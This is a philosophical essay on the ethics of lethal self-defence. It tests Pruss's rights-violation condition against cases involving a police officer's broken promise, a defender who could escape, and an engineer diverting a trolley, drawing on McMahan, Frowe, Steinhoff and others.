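The possibility of surrender doesn't fully explain why you may not shoot the officer. She will presumably put the gun away if you give up. If so, you don't need to kill her to survive, and the necessity condition forbids it whichever gun she has drawn. But you may not shoot her even when it is too late to surrender. Suppose you have driven a truck at her, the brakes have failed, and she can save herself only by shooting you. You still may not shoot her first, whether she is aiming her own gun or her friend's.

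### Defending somebody else

To set aside your part in starting the fight, suppose an armed passer-by comes round the corner. She has attacked no one and understands what is going on, including the promise. If you shout to her for help, she may not kill the officer to save you.

This case is not one of Pruss's. Two of its features are meant to rule out other explanations of the verdict. The passer-by is a stranger because some philosophers think people may give extra weight to the lives of those close to them, which might permit your brother to do what a stranger may not. You ask for help because several philosophers hold that nobody may defend a victim who refuses to be defended.

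The case of the passer-by helps to decide between Pruss's explanation and the one drawn from Ferzan. If you had kept your right to life and lost only your permission to fight back, that loss would apply only to you. A stranger who had provoked nobody would have the same reason to protect you as she would if you had surrendered and the officer were about to murder you. But she is not permitted to protect you, which suggests that you have lost your right to life.

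This test is not perfect. The encyclopedia attributes to Cécile Fabre the view that the right to use force belongs at first only to the victim, who must transfer it to anyone who helps. On that view, the passer-by may not shoot because you have no permission to transfer to her, whatever the reason you lack it. But if the officer takes aim after you surrender, the passer-by may shoot the officer, so you must then have a permission to transfer even though you started the fight. Fabre's view therefore does not support the idea that starting the fight was decisive.

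Pruss gives a further reason, in a single sentence, for rejecting the view that the threat must wrong you: an account of self-defence should extend to defending innocent victims in general. Presumably he means that if you could kill only those whose threats wrong *you*, you could not kill a man to stop him murdering a child you have never met, because he wrongs the child. Requiring instead that the threat wrong the person threatened, whoever defends him, would allow you to protect the child, but it would also allow the passer-by to kill the officer when the gun is yours, because her threat then wrongs the person threatened. Pruss's condition avoids this result and covers both you and the child, because it refers to the right to life of the person in danger.

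There are good reasons to want one account of both self-defence and the defence of others. Thomson, as quoted in the encyclopedia, holds that the permission to defend others goes "hand-in-hand" with the permission to defend oneself. She calls an attacker's loss of his right an "entirely impersonal" fact, on which anyone suitably placed may act. The law often treats the two together. Steinhoff (2014) notes in *What Is Self-Defense?* that the German Penal Code defines self-defence as the defence necessary to avert a present unlawful attack "on oneself or others", and that New York's provision covers a person who defends "himself or a third person".

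The exception is Quong's view that we may give our own lives extra weight. If he is right, a victim may sometimes kill to save himself when a stranger may not kill to save him, and no single condition will cover everything people may do to save themselves. Pruss's condition could still be the right account of the justification that victims and strangers share.

Suppose the friend who owns the gun is standing beside the officer when she pulls it on you. He is the only person she wrongs, and he has attacked nobody. He may demand his gun back, and he may forgive her or refuse to, but he may not kill her. So being wronged by a lethal threat does not entitle even a wholly innocent person to kill the person making it, if the threat wrongs him only by breaking a promise.

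### Conditions Pruss does not test

Pruss argues by elimination but considers only a few candidates, and several he leaves out are consistent with all three of his verdicts.

The most obvious one combines his two repairs. Perhaps a lethal threat justifies killing if it *gravely* wrongs the person *threatened*. When the gun is yours, the officer wrongs you, but only by breaking a fairly minor promise. When she breaks her oath, the wrong is grave, but nothing suggests that it wrongs you in particular. She swore the oath before the community, and if that means she swore it *to* the community, she wrongs you only as one of its thousands of members. So neither version tests whether a threat that gravely wrongs you justifies killing.

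Suppose you are trying to murder a police officer, and she threatens you with the gun your son used to kill himself. She was his godmother, and she swore to you at his funeral that nobody would ever use it again. She knows what seeing it pointed at you will do to you, and she chooses it anyway over her own gun. She wrongs you gravely and cruelly, but you may not kill her for it, and neither may a passer-by. The combined condition therefore fails too, although the verdict here is less immediate than in Pruss's cases.

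Another possible condition is that the threat has to be wrong *because it is lethal*. The officer would have been within her rights to threaten you with her own gun, so only her choice of weapon is wrong. This condition rules out all of Pruss's cases without mentioning anybody's right to life. To test it, suppose that the officer has left the police and entered a religious order, and has vowed never again to threaten anyone's life, even to save her own. You come to the convent to kill her in revenge for an old arrest, and she breaks her vow and draws a gun. If the vow binds her, her threat is wrong because it is lethal, and no other gun would have made it right. You still may not kill her, because although she may have wronged God or her order, she has not wronged you. People who think that no vow could bind someone to let herself be murdered will not accept that her threat is wrong, so the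 case gives them no reason to reject the condition.

A third possibility is that the victim must be innocent. Pruss speaks of defending innocent victims, and in his cases you are not innocent. But if "innocent" means free of blame, the condition is too strict, because you may still defend yourself after you surrender, even though you are still to blame for the attack. If it means only that you are not currently liable to be killed, then calling you innocent means that you have your right to life, and the condition is the same as Pruss's.

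A condition based on the threatener's attitude is harder to rule out. One could loosen Quong's account of the mistaken homeowner and say that a lethal threat justifies killing if the person who makes it shows contempt for the victim's right to life, whether or not the victim still has that right. The officer shows no such contempt, because she has every reason to believe that she is permitted to shoot you and disregards only her promise. The officer cases are therefore as consistent with this condition as with Pruss's.

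Gabi does show contempt for Jill's right to life, or for what she takes to be Jill's right. Steinhoff's example can therefore separate the two conditions if Gabi's shot would be lethal and nothing less will save Bill. Jill, with her knife raised over Bill, sees Gabi taking aim. Pruss's condition forbids Jill to kill Gabi, because Gabi is not about to violate any of Jill's rights, while the contempt condition permits it. Pruss's condition seems to give the better answer, since a passer-by who knew all the facts should not protect Jill when only Gabi's shot will save Bill. But as far as Gabi knows, she is attempting murder, and people who think liability depends on culpability may reasonably disagree.

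One might also keep Pruss's emphasis on rights but hold that threats other than lethal ones, such as rape or enslavement, can justify killing too. His cases do not count against this view, since he discusses only threats to life.

The officer's case also bears on the dispute that Bowen and Goodrich began. What they call the Wrong Restriction says that a person is liable for an act only if it would wrong *someone*, and the officer's act wrongs her friend. The Impermissibility Restriction says that a person is liable only if her act would be impermissible, as the officer's is. She meets both conditions but is not liable to be killed. This refutes neither restriction, because each is meant only as a necessary condition for liability. But anyone who accepts one of them must add something to explain why you may not kill her. Those who accept the Wrong Restriction could add that the act must wrong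 the person in danger by violating his right to life. It is less clear what Bowen and Goodrich could add, because they think a person can be liable for an act that wrongs nobody.

### How much rests on intuition

Pruss states his verdicts without arguing for them. He says that the wrong of the broken promise is "irrelevant" to your self-defence and that the oath "surely" does not justify killing. The post gives readers who do not share these intuitions no reason to accept them.

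It would be hard to find such a person in the case of the friend's gun. The verdict on the oath is somewhat less secure because it depends on how seriously one takes oaths. The verdict on your own gun assumes that you still have a claim against the officer that she keep her promise to you. Even if either verdict is wrong, the first version still refutes the simple view that any wrongful, voluntary and culpable lethal threat is enough.

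The standard theories of liability give the same verdict, but they are not independent evidence for it, because their definitions of an unjust threat already contain the distinction that Pruss argues for. By Ferzan and McMahan's definition, the officer's threat to you is not unjust, because you are liable to it. Helen Frowe, in a passage that Bowen and Goodrich quote, calls a threat unjust when it is a threat of harm to "a person who has a right not to suffer that harm". Pruss's cases add a reason for the distinction by showing what goes wrong if one replaces "unjust" with "wrongful" without further qualification.

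Criminal law offers some independent support, because lawyers have had to decide which breaches of duty count as attacks. According to Steinhoff, commentators on the German code define an attack as a violation, or threatened violation, of a legally protected interest by human action. He prefers this to New York's wording, "physical force". The evil queen who offers Snow White a poisoned apple uses no physical force in the ordinary sense, yet anyone may tackle her if there is no other way to save Snow White. A definition in terms of protected interests covers poisoning as well as stabbing, so the weapon is irrelevant, as it is when the officer chooses between two guns.

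The German definition needs a limit, however, since contracts also give people legally protected rights. Steinhoff (2018) reports in *Replies* that German law does not treat the violation of merely contractual rights as an attack. If your milkman decides not to deliver the milk, you may not defend yourself against him. Steinhoff thinks this also makes intuitive sense where there is no state, though he doubts that any single conclusive reason explains it. An officer's promise to a friend is much like the milkman's agreement to deliver milk, and if breaking it is not an attack even on the friend, it can hardly be an attack on you.

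Steinhoff mentions one exception. If the milkman knows that you need the milk to survive and withholds it in order to kill you, he may well be attacking you. He breaks the same contract as before, but now he also threatens your life. So a broken promise can be part of a threat that justifies killing, if breaking it also violates the victim's right to life. The officer's promise concerned only a gun, and breaking it put you in no more danger than keeping it would have.

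## A defender shoots when she could have escaped

The officer with two guns must shoot to survive, and her only fault is choosing the wrong gun. Suppose instead that a defender does not need to shoot. This case is not in Pruss's post, but it is a harder test of his condition than the promise case, since the defender's threat is now wrong because of what it will do to the attacker.

In Jump, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gunman trying to kill a woman chases her to the edge of a cliff. She has a gun, but she also has a parachute he doesn't know about and could jump to safety at little risk. Bowen and Goodrich use a more everyday case from McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016). A man is about to murder a woman. She can kill him, or she can retreat at no risk or cost and call the police, who will subdue him without hurting him.

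Most philosophers agree that both women should leave. They disagree about whether a woman wrongs her attacker if she stays and shoots him. If she violates his right to life, then her threat is of the kind that Pruss says justifies lethal self-defence, and a would-be murderer may kill his victim to save himself.

### What necessity requires

The simplest reading of necessity, on which a defender must use the least harmful means that will work, is not quite right, because harm to a person who is liable to it counts for less. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim can survive either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off and breaking his own arm. He may push, even though jumping would do less harm.

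The chance of success matters too. McMahan imagines a victim who can either kill two murderers, with a 99 per cent chance of saving herself, or do something that is certain to save her but will kill a bystander. She should kill the murderers. He concludes that the necessary option is the one with the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, even if another is slightly more reliable. This sometimes protects attackers. If a barely negligent man is about to paralyse a woman, and killing him is certain to prevent it while a harmless alternative has a 99.9 per cent chance, McMahan thinks she should accept the one-in-a-thousand risk.

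An alternative must also be available, and the encyclopedia suggests that availability depends on the defender's evidence. A hidden trapdoor does not make shooting unnecessary if the victim has no reason to think it exists. The woman on the cliff knows about her parachute, but she might be permitted to shoot if the wind were strong. Frowe, in *Liability and Necessity*, thinks that even a modest doubt about landing safely would be enough to permit it.

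It is harder to say how far back in time to look for alternatives. A victim who destroys his Taser during an attack, leaving himself only his gun, seems to violate necessity when he shoots. But *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force* (Fabre 2021) discusses Quong's example of a woman who goes to a party despite reliable information that a man there will attack her. Quong holds that she may kill him in self-defence when he does. Otherwise, he argues, people who kill abusive partners would wrong those partners whenever they could have taken steps to avoid the partners' anger.

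### If the attacker is liable only to necessary harm

McMahan holds that a person can be liable only to harm that is necessary. Philosophers call this view *internalism*, since it makes necessity internal to liability. It implies that the gunman at the cliff keeps his right not to be killed, because his victim can save herself without killing him.

McMahan's main argument rests on the difference between liability and desert. If a person deserves harm, that is a reason to inflict it even if it does no further good. Liability determines who should bear harm when somebody must, and in the cliff case nobody has to. Apart from anything the gunman deserves, shooting him is therefore gratuitous, and McMahan holds that nobody can be liable to gratuitous harm.

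The principle behind Thomson's argument about the truck driver is also internalist as it stands. It applies only when killing is the only way to protect the victim's right, and the woman with the parachute has another way. Under Uniacke's formula, the gunman loses his right to life whether or not his victim can escape, because he is still an unjust immediate threat. The two accounts agree about ordinary attackers but disagree about this case.

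Internalism has an awkward result, which follows in a few steps:

1. The gunman is liable only to necessary harm.
2. Killing him is unnecessary, so he keeps his right not to be killed.
3. If his victim aims at him instead of jumping, she threatens to violate that right, voluntarily and without excuse.
4. A person who does that is liable to lethal force if nothing less will stop her.
5. So if the gunman can save himself only by killing her, he may kill her.

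Often the gunman could save himself by dropping his gun, and then he is not permitted to shoot. But the defender may not have time to notice that he has given up. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability* (2016), lists the further implications that the gunman would be owed compensation and that other people would be permitted, or even obliged, to help him against his victim. Bowen is an internalist himself, and thinks further arguments might block some of these results.

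### Who is responsible for the danger

McMahan and Draper each reply that the gunman is more responsible than his victim for the fact that one of them must be harmed, so he may not shift the harm to her. The encyclopedia objects that her choice is what makes harm unavoidable. He may be more to blame for trying to kill her than she is for trying to kill him, but it doesn't follow that he is more responsible for the threat *she* poses.

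McMahan noticed a different problem with the reply. He holds that when harm is unavoidable and cannot be divided, the person most responsible for that situation is liable to the harm. Once the woman decides to shoot, harm is unavoidable, and if the gunman is the most responsible, he becomes liable. Her decision to wrong him would then mean that she does not wrong him, which is absurd. McMahan responds that a person can be liable in relation to one agent and not another. The gunman is not liable to be killed by the woman, because she can avoid all harm. But a third party who can stop her only by killing her must choose which of the two dies, and the gunman is liable to be left to die. For the same reason, the gunman must let her kill him rather than kill her.

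The attacker need not let the defender shoot him if he can stop her with much less force. McMahan thinks the attacker may injure her hand by knocking the gun out of it, at least if doing so also disables him and leaves her safe. McMahan also thinks that if she were ninety-five with a few months to live, and the attacker were twenty, it might not be disproportionate for him to kill her, which will reassure few critics of internalism.

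Making liability relative to particular agents removes the contradiction, but it doesn't answer the encyclopedia's objection. McMahan argues that the attacker is more responsible because the attacker acts "even more wrongly", but that is a claim about how bad the attacker's conduct is. McMahan might do better to rely on that claim directly. The death becomes unavoidable only because both people choose wrongly, and it seems fair that the one who does the greater wrong should bear it.

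A variant of the case supports this suggestion. Suppose the attacker has some reason to believe that the woman is about to murder an innocent person, and decides, mistakenly but not culpably, that he should kill her. She knows he is mistaken and could safely retreat, but stays to kill him. McMahan says that a third party may now kill her to save him, because she is the culpable one.

The encyclopedia mentions another solution, which is to separate a person's liability from his right to defend himself. The gunman would keep his right not to be killed, but he could not defend it by force because he started the attack. Ferzan says something similar about Enemy, who provokes Rival into punching him. But this does not explain why a stranger, who did not start the attack, may not kill the woman to save the gunman.

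### If he is liable whatever she could have done

*Externalists* hold that an attacker's liability depends on facts about him and what he has done, not on what alternatives his victim has. On this view, the woman at the cliff acts wrongly if she shoots, but she does not wrong the gunman, and he has no right to shoot back. She is in much the same position as the officer who draws her friend's gun.

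Frowe finds this view attractive because an attacker cannot reasonably complain that his victim should have looked for another way out. Firth and Quong also object that internalism lets an attacker's right not to be killed depend on luck, such as whether he happened to chase a skilled parachutist. Frowe once thought this a strong objection but came to doubt it, because the gunman is trying to put his victim in a situation she cannot escape, where he would be liable to be killed. Her parachute can only give him more protection than he would have in that situation, so he has no grounds for complaint.

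Fabre makes the externalist verdict more attractive by describing how attacks often unfold. A man on a picnic dislikes the food his date has packed. He punches her, shouts that he will kill her and puts a knife to her throat. She can either kill him or knee him in the groin and run to the car. Fabre denies that she owes it to him to run, because he could stop at every stage.

The verdict is much harder to accept when the attacker is blameless. Suppose the murderer's harmless twin could save himself from the mistaken homeowner by stepping aside, but kills her instead. An externalist can say that this is wrong, but not that it wrongs *her*. The encyclopedia calls the supposed wrong "impersonal", like the wrong of felling a tree that belongs to nobody. Yet the homeowner clearly has a complaint, and her family might well be entitled to compensation.

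Frowe suggests that a defender must sacrifice more to spare an attacker who is barely responsible than to spare a malicious one. This explains why it would be worse to kill the homeowner than the gunman, but not why the homeowner in particular has a complaint. Internalism explains the complaint easily, and McMahan can also accept that killing the homeowner is worse. The same harm can wrong two people to different degrees even if neither is liable to it. A reckless driver who veers off the road and kills a man asleep on the shoulder wrongs him less than she would wrong someone walking well away from the road, because the sleeper took a risk.

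Fabre holds that a woman who could have left does not wrong a culpable attacker by killing him, but does wrong a blamelessly mistaken one if she knows he is mistaken. This view gives plausible verdicts about both the gunman and the homeowner, but it is harder to reconcile with another of McMahan's examples, in which a third party injures the woman's hand by knocking the gun from it to stop her killing her attacker needlessly. McMahan thinks that she is liable to this injury, and that it is hard to see why she would be if killing him would not wrong him. One could justify the injury as a lesser evil, since a hurt hand is much less bad than a death. But then the injury would wrong her, and she could demand compensation from the person who stopped her. The remaining possibility is that she is liable for an act that wrongs nobody, which Bowen and Goodrich allow.

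### The poisoner

The encyclopedia calls Frowe's position *proportionate means externalism*. On this view, a person can be liable to more harm than the least harmful defence would cause, but the harm must be proportionate and a means of averting the threat. The gunman is liable, since shooting him would stop him. But a woman who has been slowly poisoning a man for weeks is not liable to be killed once he has swallowed a lethal dose that has no antidote, because killing her cannot save him. Standard externalism still makes her liable, which is hard to distinguish from saying that she deserves to die.

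McMahan argues against the view that harm must be effective but need not be necessary. A man rushes at a woman with a meat cleaver, and she has one bullet. She can shoot him in one leg, which will stop him, or wait until his legs are in line and shoot through both. If she had two bullets, stopped him with one and then fired the other into his good leg, she would clearly wrong him. McMahan sees no important difference between this and shooting one bullet through both legs. But Frowe could agree that both acts wrong him, because the wound to the second leg averts nothing in either case. McMahan notices this complication and sets it aside.

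Bowen's objection is more difficult for Frowe. On her view, the gunman is still liable to be shot, although the harm is gratuitous because his victim would gain as much by jumping. Frowe allows a liable person to protect himself by means that harm nobody, so the gunman may presumably hide behind a rock. If he has no harmless way to protect himself, he must let his victim shoot him.

The poisoner also brings back the problem of the attacker's right to resist. If she is not liable to defensive harm, she keeps her right not to be killed. If the dying man then reaches for a gun to kill her, it seems that she may shoot him first, and so finish the murder herself. Frowe says that other attackers whose victims cannot stop them may be liable on some ground besides defence, such as punishment or the victim's dignity. That answer may be right here too, but internalists can also give it.

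### A second right

Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong propose that an attacker forfeits his ordinary right not to be harmed, but keeps a *humanitarian right* not to be seriously harmed when others can avoid harming him without sacrificing much themselves. According to the encyclopedia, they base this right on people's urgent needs and hold that nobody can forfeit it. The woman at the cliff therefore wrongs the gunman if she shoots, and so does the dying man if he kills his poisoner.

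The proposal also limits what the gunman may do about it. As Frowe reports their argument, the humanitarian duty requires people to bear only low costs, so someone who breaches it is liable to only a low degree of force. The gunman may use modest force against his victim but may not kill her. The views then differ as follows, leaving aside punishment and desert:

| View | Does shooting the gunman wrong him? | May he resist by force? | Does killing the poisoner wrong her? |
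|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism, without McMahan's reply | Yes | Yes, by killing if necessary | Yes |
| Internalism, with McMahan's reply | Yes | Yes, but not normally by killing | Yes |
| Standard externalism | No | No | No |
| Proportionate means externalism | No | No | Yes |
| Firth and Quong | Yes, through the humanitarian right | Yes, but only modestly | Yes, through the humanitarian right |

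Frowe doubts that the defender would be liable only to modest force. A jogger could pull a swimmer out of a river at the risk of a sprained wrist, but he runs on. Further downstream, he can save her only at the risk of a broken leg. Frowe thinks he must now accept the greater risk, because he passed up the chance to do his duty at less risk. If so, a woman who passes up her chance to escape by jumping may also become liable to more than modest force.

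Clark criticised the proposal in *The Demands of Necessity* (2023), and others have questioned whether there are two rights. Steinhoff, in *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, calls the distinction spurious. Fabre criticises Quong's later version, on which the attacker keeps a right to be *rescued* when this would not burden the rescuer much. A woman should plausibly pull her attacker out of a lake if she can do it safely, but declining to shoot him is not rescuing him. Fabre adds that the view is incoherent, because the attacker would have forfeited his right that his victim not kill him, yet still have that right through his right to be rescued.

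The charge of incoherence seems mistaken. Suppose Ben may not enter Ann's garden because it is hers, and also because he promised her that he wouldn't. If she sells the garden, she loses one claim against him and keeps the other. The gunman could likewise lose one claim not to be killed and keep another with a different basis. Fabre's point about rescue is stronger, and Joseph and Pummer develop a related one in *Rescue and Necessity* (2023). They consider a defender who blows off an attacker's arms and legs with a large grenade when a smaller one would have stopped him and taken off only his left arm. On Quong's view, the defender has failed to rescue three limbs. Joseph and Pummer argue that unnecessary harm violates a more stringent right than the right to be rescued. If they are right, it is less clear that violating this right makes the defender liable to only modest force.

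This dispute affects whether Pruss's condition is enough to justify killing. If internalism is true, the woman at the cliff threatens to violate the gunman's right to life, so meeting the condition is not enough to justify killing her, unless McMahan's reply fails and the gunman may kill her. If Firth and Quong are right, the gunman has forfeited one right but keeps a humanitarian right that also forbids her to kill him. Pruss's condition permits him to kill her if the humanitarian right is part of his right to life, but not if "the right to life" refers only to the right he forfeited. The second reading requires us to separate two claims that both protect him from being shot, whereas the case of the promise required us to separate a claim about a gun from a claim about a life.

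Even that may not be enough for the homeowner. If the twin shoots her when he could have stepped aside, he breaches the same humanitarian duty as the woman at the cliff, so on Firth and Quong's account the homeowner may resist with only modest force. Fabre is inclined to think people must accept greater burdens to spare a mistaken attacker than a culpable one, which would make the twin's breach more serious. If a stranger knew that the twin understood the homeowner's mistake, and could save her only by shooting him, the stranger surely would not have to let her die.

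## An engineer turns a trolley towards one person to save five

A person is sometimes justified, and not merely excused, in killing somebody who has done nothing to lose his right to life. In Defensive Trolley, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. An engineer is about to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill a workman. The workman can stop her only by using a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill her. If he does, the five will die.

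Many people think that the workman may throw the grenade even if the engineer may turn the trolley as the lesser evil. In that case, the engineer is what McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, calls a *justified threatener*, because her act is justified but will infringe her victim's rights. He contrasts this with a *just threatener*, who threatens only a harm to which the victim is liable. The police officer who draws her gun on an attacker is a just threatener, and the attacker has no right to resist her. The workman has attacked nobody, so it is much less clear whether he may resist the engineer.

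### Does a justification protect the engineer?

According to the encyclopedia, Steinhoff, David Rodin, Adam Hosein and Draper all hold that justified threateners are liable to defensive harm. On their view, threatening the workman with a harm to which he is not liable is enough to make the engineer liable. Her good reason for doing so does not remove his right not to be killed.

One argument for this view is based on compensation. In an example from Rodin's *Justifying Harm*, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The man acts well, but many people would say that he owes the bystander something. If being justified does not cancel that debt, perhaps it does not cancel liability to force either. The encyclopedia replies that people whose houses the state demolishes to build a road are entitled to compensation, but may not fight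 off the demolition crew.

McMahan makes a similar reply using the example of a passer-by who finds a man in a diabetic coma, breaks into an empty house and takes insulin that saves him. Tort law would make the passer-by pay the owner. But if the owner had been at home and refused to give up the insulin, he would not have been permitted to use harmful force to keep it. McMahan also doubts that the passer-by should have to pay, since it would be fairer to charge the diabetic, who gained from the theft.

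Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, answers by changing the case. Suppose the house contains two equally effective doses of insulin, and the passer-by takes the far more expensive one out of spite. He has no justification for taking that dose, but the owner still may not stop him if doing so would leave no time to fetch the other. The owner must stand aside because a life is at stake, whether or not the passer-by is justified. Steinhoff is right about this, so the insulin case does not show that a justification protects anyone from liability.

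McMahan's main argument uses a larger case. Five airmen fighting a just war are about to bomb a military target, which will save a hundred civilians. The explosion will also throw debris across a border and kill the five inhabitants of a neutral village. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun. In 2005 McMahan defended the common view that they may shoot the plane down. He now thinks they may not, though he does not claim his arguments are decisive.

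McMahan argues that if the airmen were liable, they would have no right to defend themselves against the villagers, even though the only relevant difference between the two groups would be that the airmen justifiably attacked first. Neutral strangers could also kill the airmen to save the villagers, and so could the enemy soldiers whose own crimes made the raid necessary. He finds this last implication especially hard to accept.

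Steinhoff replies that it matters who attacked first, because the villagers had threatened nobody when the airmen endangered their lives. He adds that the airmen may still fire back, because their mission is so important. As for strangers, he denies that a person's lack of a right not to be killed is a reason to kill him. A 500-year-old oak has no right not to be cut down, but that doesn't justify cutting it down. A neutral stranger is therefore not justified in shooting at the airmen, while the villagers are.

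This answers McMahan's point about strangers, but it also means that if the workman may throw the grenade, the engineer's liability is only part of the justification. The other part is that the workman has a special reason to prefer his own life to the lives of the five.

Steinhoff also argues that McMahan's view has an ugly implication of its own. Suppose five hundred other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, will try to protect the five. On McMahan's account, the justified airmen are not liable to be killed, so each villager who fires at them becomes liable. The air force would then be allowed to kill all five hundred to save a hundred civilians. A limit on how many liable people one may kill would prevent this, and according to the encyclopedia, McMahan proposed a separate proportionality constraint of this kind in 2017.

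McMahan, Frowe and Quong agree that the engineer is not liable. McMahan and Quong each derive this from their accounts of liability. McMahan sees no reason of justice to direct an unavoidable harm towards someone who acts with moral justification. Quong argues that the engineer does not treat the workman as if he lacked rights, because saving the five justifies her act despite his right.

Steinhoff objects that the villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right of self-defence, so McMahan cannot consistently say that they keep their right to life but may not defend it. However, a right to life doesn't include permission to defend it against just anyone. The workman may not save himself by killing a bystander who is not liable, and the two sides disagree about whether the engineer is liable.

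### What the workman may do if she is not liable

Even if the engineer is not liable, the workman may have a personal permission to put his own life first. Quong thinks the workman may kill her for this reason, at least when doing so does not prevent her from saving the five. In Defensive Trolley, the grenade does prevent her from saving them. But Quong's permission would apply if the trolley had already turned and the workman could shield himself only by setting off an explosion that would kill the engineer.

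In 2005 McMahan relied on a personal permission to favour one's own life, but he has since rejected it. He imagines someone who can escape a murderer only by running across a wobbly public bridge, which will throw a stranger sitting on it to her death. Few people think the fugitive may do this, but the permission seems to allow it. Quong replies that the stranger has a prior claim to the space, so the fugitive would be saving himself by using something that is hers. McMahan finds this strained, since the bridge is public and the fugitive would also survive if she were not there.

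He also argues from the number of people killed. Most people who distinguish intended killing from killing as a side effect think intended killing is harder to justify. So if the five villagers may intentionally kill the five airmen, it seems they may instead save themselves by a means that kills six bystanders as a side effect, which hardly anyone accepts. Steinhoff rejects the distinction, so this argument would not persuade him, but he too thinks self-preference cannot justify killing people who are not liable.

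McMahan does think that the workman may save himself *harmlessly*, for example by jamming the switch by remote control. The workman would not have to turn the trolley towards himself to save the five, and McMahan thinks this comes close to showing that he need not let someone else do it. The five would then die, but McMahan gives less weight to preventing a rescue than to killing. You may kill a murderer who is attacking you even if he is a surgeon who would otherwise save two patients tomorrow, but you may not defend yourself with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks that even jamming the switch would be wrong if enough lives were at stake.

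Frowe argues that the workman may not defend himself against the engineer. In her view, people are typically required, and not just permitted, to save others when they have a lesser-evil justification for it. The engineer can save five people at no risk to herself, and if the harm to the workman is proportionate, it is hard to see what would release her from the ordinary duty to rescue. If she is required to turn the trolley, Frowe says, the workman cannot also be permitted to stop her. He also may not kill her to save himself once the five are safe, because she is not liable to be killed and killing her is not the lesser evil.

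Most philosophers who have considered whether the engineer must turn the trolley, including Thomson, think that she need not. Even if Frowe is right that she must, the workman might still be free to interfere. He would lose his life, while she would lose nothing, and so great a loss normally releases people from duties to help. If it means that he need not pull the lever himself, he might also be free to interfere by pressing a harmless button.

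### Infringing a right and violating it

Pruss does not discuss justified threateners, and his condition that the threat must wrong the person threatened "by violating the right to life" could be read in two ways when applied to them. If "violating" a right means infringing it, with or without justification, the engineer is about to violate the workman's right, and the condition supports Steinhoff's verdict that the workman may kill her. If it means infringing the right without justification, as it does for Thomson, her threat does not meet the condition.

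Pruss almost certainly needs the narrower meaning. He is trying to identify what kind of *wrongful* threat justifies killing, and the engineer does nothing wrong. The wider meaning would also allow two people to fight each other to the death, both acting justly and neither mistaken about the facts, which Pruss found hard to believe in July. On Steinhoff's view, the workman may throw the grenade and the engineer may shoot him first to save the five, though neither is mistaken about the facts.

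McMahan thinks such fights are possible, though he no longer thinks the villagers and airmen are an example. Suppose guards at the Colosseum will kill two prisoners unless they fight to the death. It is better for one to survive than for both to die, so each seems justified in trying to kill the other. This case shows that Pruss's July claim is too general, but it doesn't support the workman. Each prisoner's justification is that otherwise both will die, whereas the grenade would lead to more deaths.

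The philosopher of law Alec Walen, whom Marshall interviewed in *On Permissible Killing*, does not accept that there are two meanings to choose between. He finds the idea of permissibly wronging somebody obscure. He thinks people have *claims* of varying strength, and that a claim amounts to a right only if it is strong enough, when weighed against all the others, to settle what an agent must do. The workman has a claim not to be killed, but if the engineer may turn the trolley, he has no right that she refrain. Walen can still say that the workman may deserve compensation, normally from the people whose claims justified shifting their burden onto him. On this view, no permissible act infringes a right, so Pruss's condition excludes the engineer on either meaning.

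### An engineer who has sworn not to touch the switch

Understanding a violation as an unjustified infringement still leaves an ambiguity, which appears if we add the oath from Pruss's officer case to the trolley case, a combination that is not his. Suppose the engineer has sworn before God and the community never to touch this switch, and that the oath makes it wrong for her to turn the trolley. Her act infringes the workman's right to life and is impermissible, but it would be permissible if she had not sworn the oath. Assuming the workman could not permissibly have killed an engineer who had sworn nothing, may he kill her?

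The answer depends on how we state the condition for lethal self-defence:

| The threat must ... | Engineer who has sworn nothing | Sworn engineer | Engineer with nobody on the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| infringe the right to life | Condition met | Condition met | Condition met |
| be wrong, and infringe the right to life | Not met | Condition met | Condition met |
| be wrong *because* it infringes the right to life | Not met | Not met | Condition met |

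The engineer in the last column saves nobody and is a murderer, so the workman may kill her under all three conditions. If it is enough for the threat to be wrong and to infringe his right, he may kill the sworn engineer too. If the threat must be wrong because it infringes his right, the sworn engineer is in the same position as a colleague who has sworn nothing.

It is very hard to believe that the oath gives the workman a right to kill the engineer. Suppose two engineers are running to the switch from opposite ends of the yard, and only one of them has sworn the oath. Whichever arrives first will turn the trolley and save the five. If the oath gives the workman that right, he may kill the sworn engineer but must let the other kill him, although both would do the same thing to him for the same reason. He could complain that he would have lived if the sworn engineer had kept her word. But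 he could make the same complaint if she had broken a promise to her husband to be home by six, and that would not give him a right to kill her.

Steinhoff thinks the workman may kill any engineer who turns the trolley towards him, whether or not she has sworn the oath. So even on his view, the oath does not add to what the workman may do.

In a related case from Larry Alexander, a man turns a trolley to kill someone on a side track, unaware that he is saving five people on the main one. Alexander holds that a victim who knows about the five is not justified in trying to stop the man, though he may have an excuse or a personal permission. The man's murderous intention is a serious fault and, unlike the engineer's oath, concerns the victim directly. If his fault does not justify the victim in stopping him, the engineer's should not justify killing her.

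The sworn engineer also poses a problem for familiar definitions. McMahan calls an act justified only if it is permissible and supported by a positive moral reason. Her act is not permissible, so his rule that justification exempts people from liability does not protect her. Because she is responsible for a threat to someone who is not liable, his account seems to make her liable to be killed. Thomson's principle about the truck driver has a similar result, because the sworn engineer's infringement is impermissible and so counts as a violation.

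McMahan could avoid this by saying that only a justification for harming *this victim* exempts a person from liability. His idea that liability is about who should fairly bear a harm supports the change, since an oath about a switch seems irrelevant to fairness between the engineer and the workman. Quong's view needs no change, because the engineer who swore the oath fully recognises the workman's right and disregards only the oath.

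Vallentyne comes closest to the definition that Pruss needs. *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators* defines a violation as an intrusion that is impermissible "because it wrongs the right-holder without any overriding justification". The sworn engineer's act is not a violation in this sense, since saving the five overrides the workman's right. Nor is it what Vallentyne calls a permissible infringement, because it is impermissible. His classification has no place for an act that infringes a right but is wrong for some other reason.

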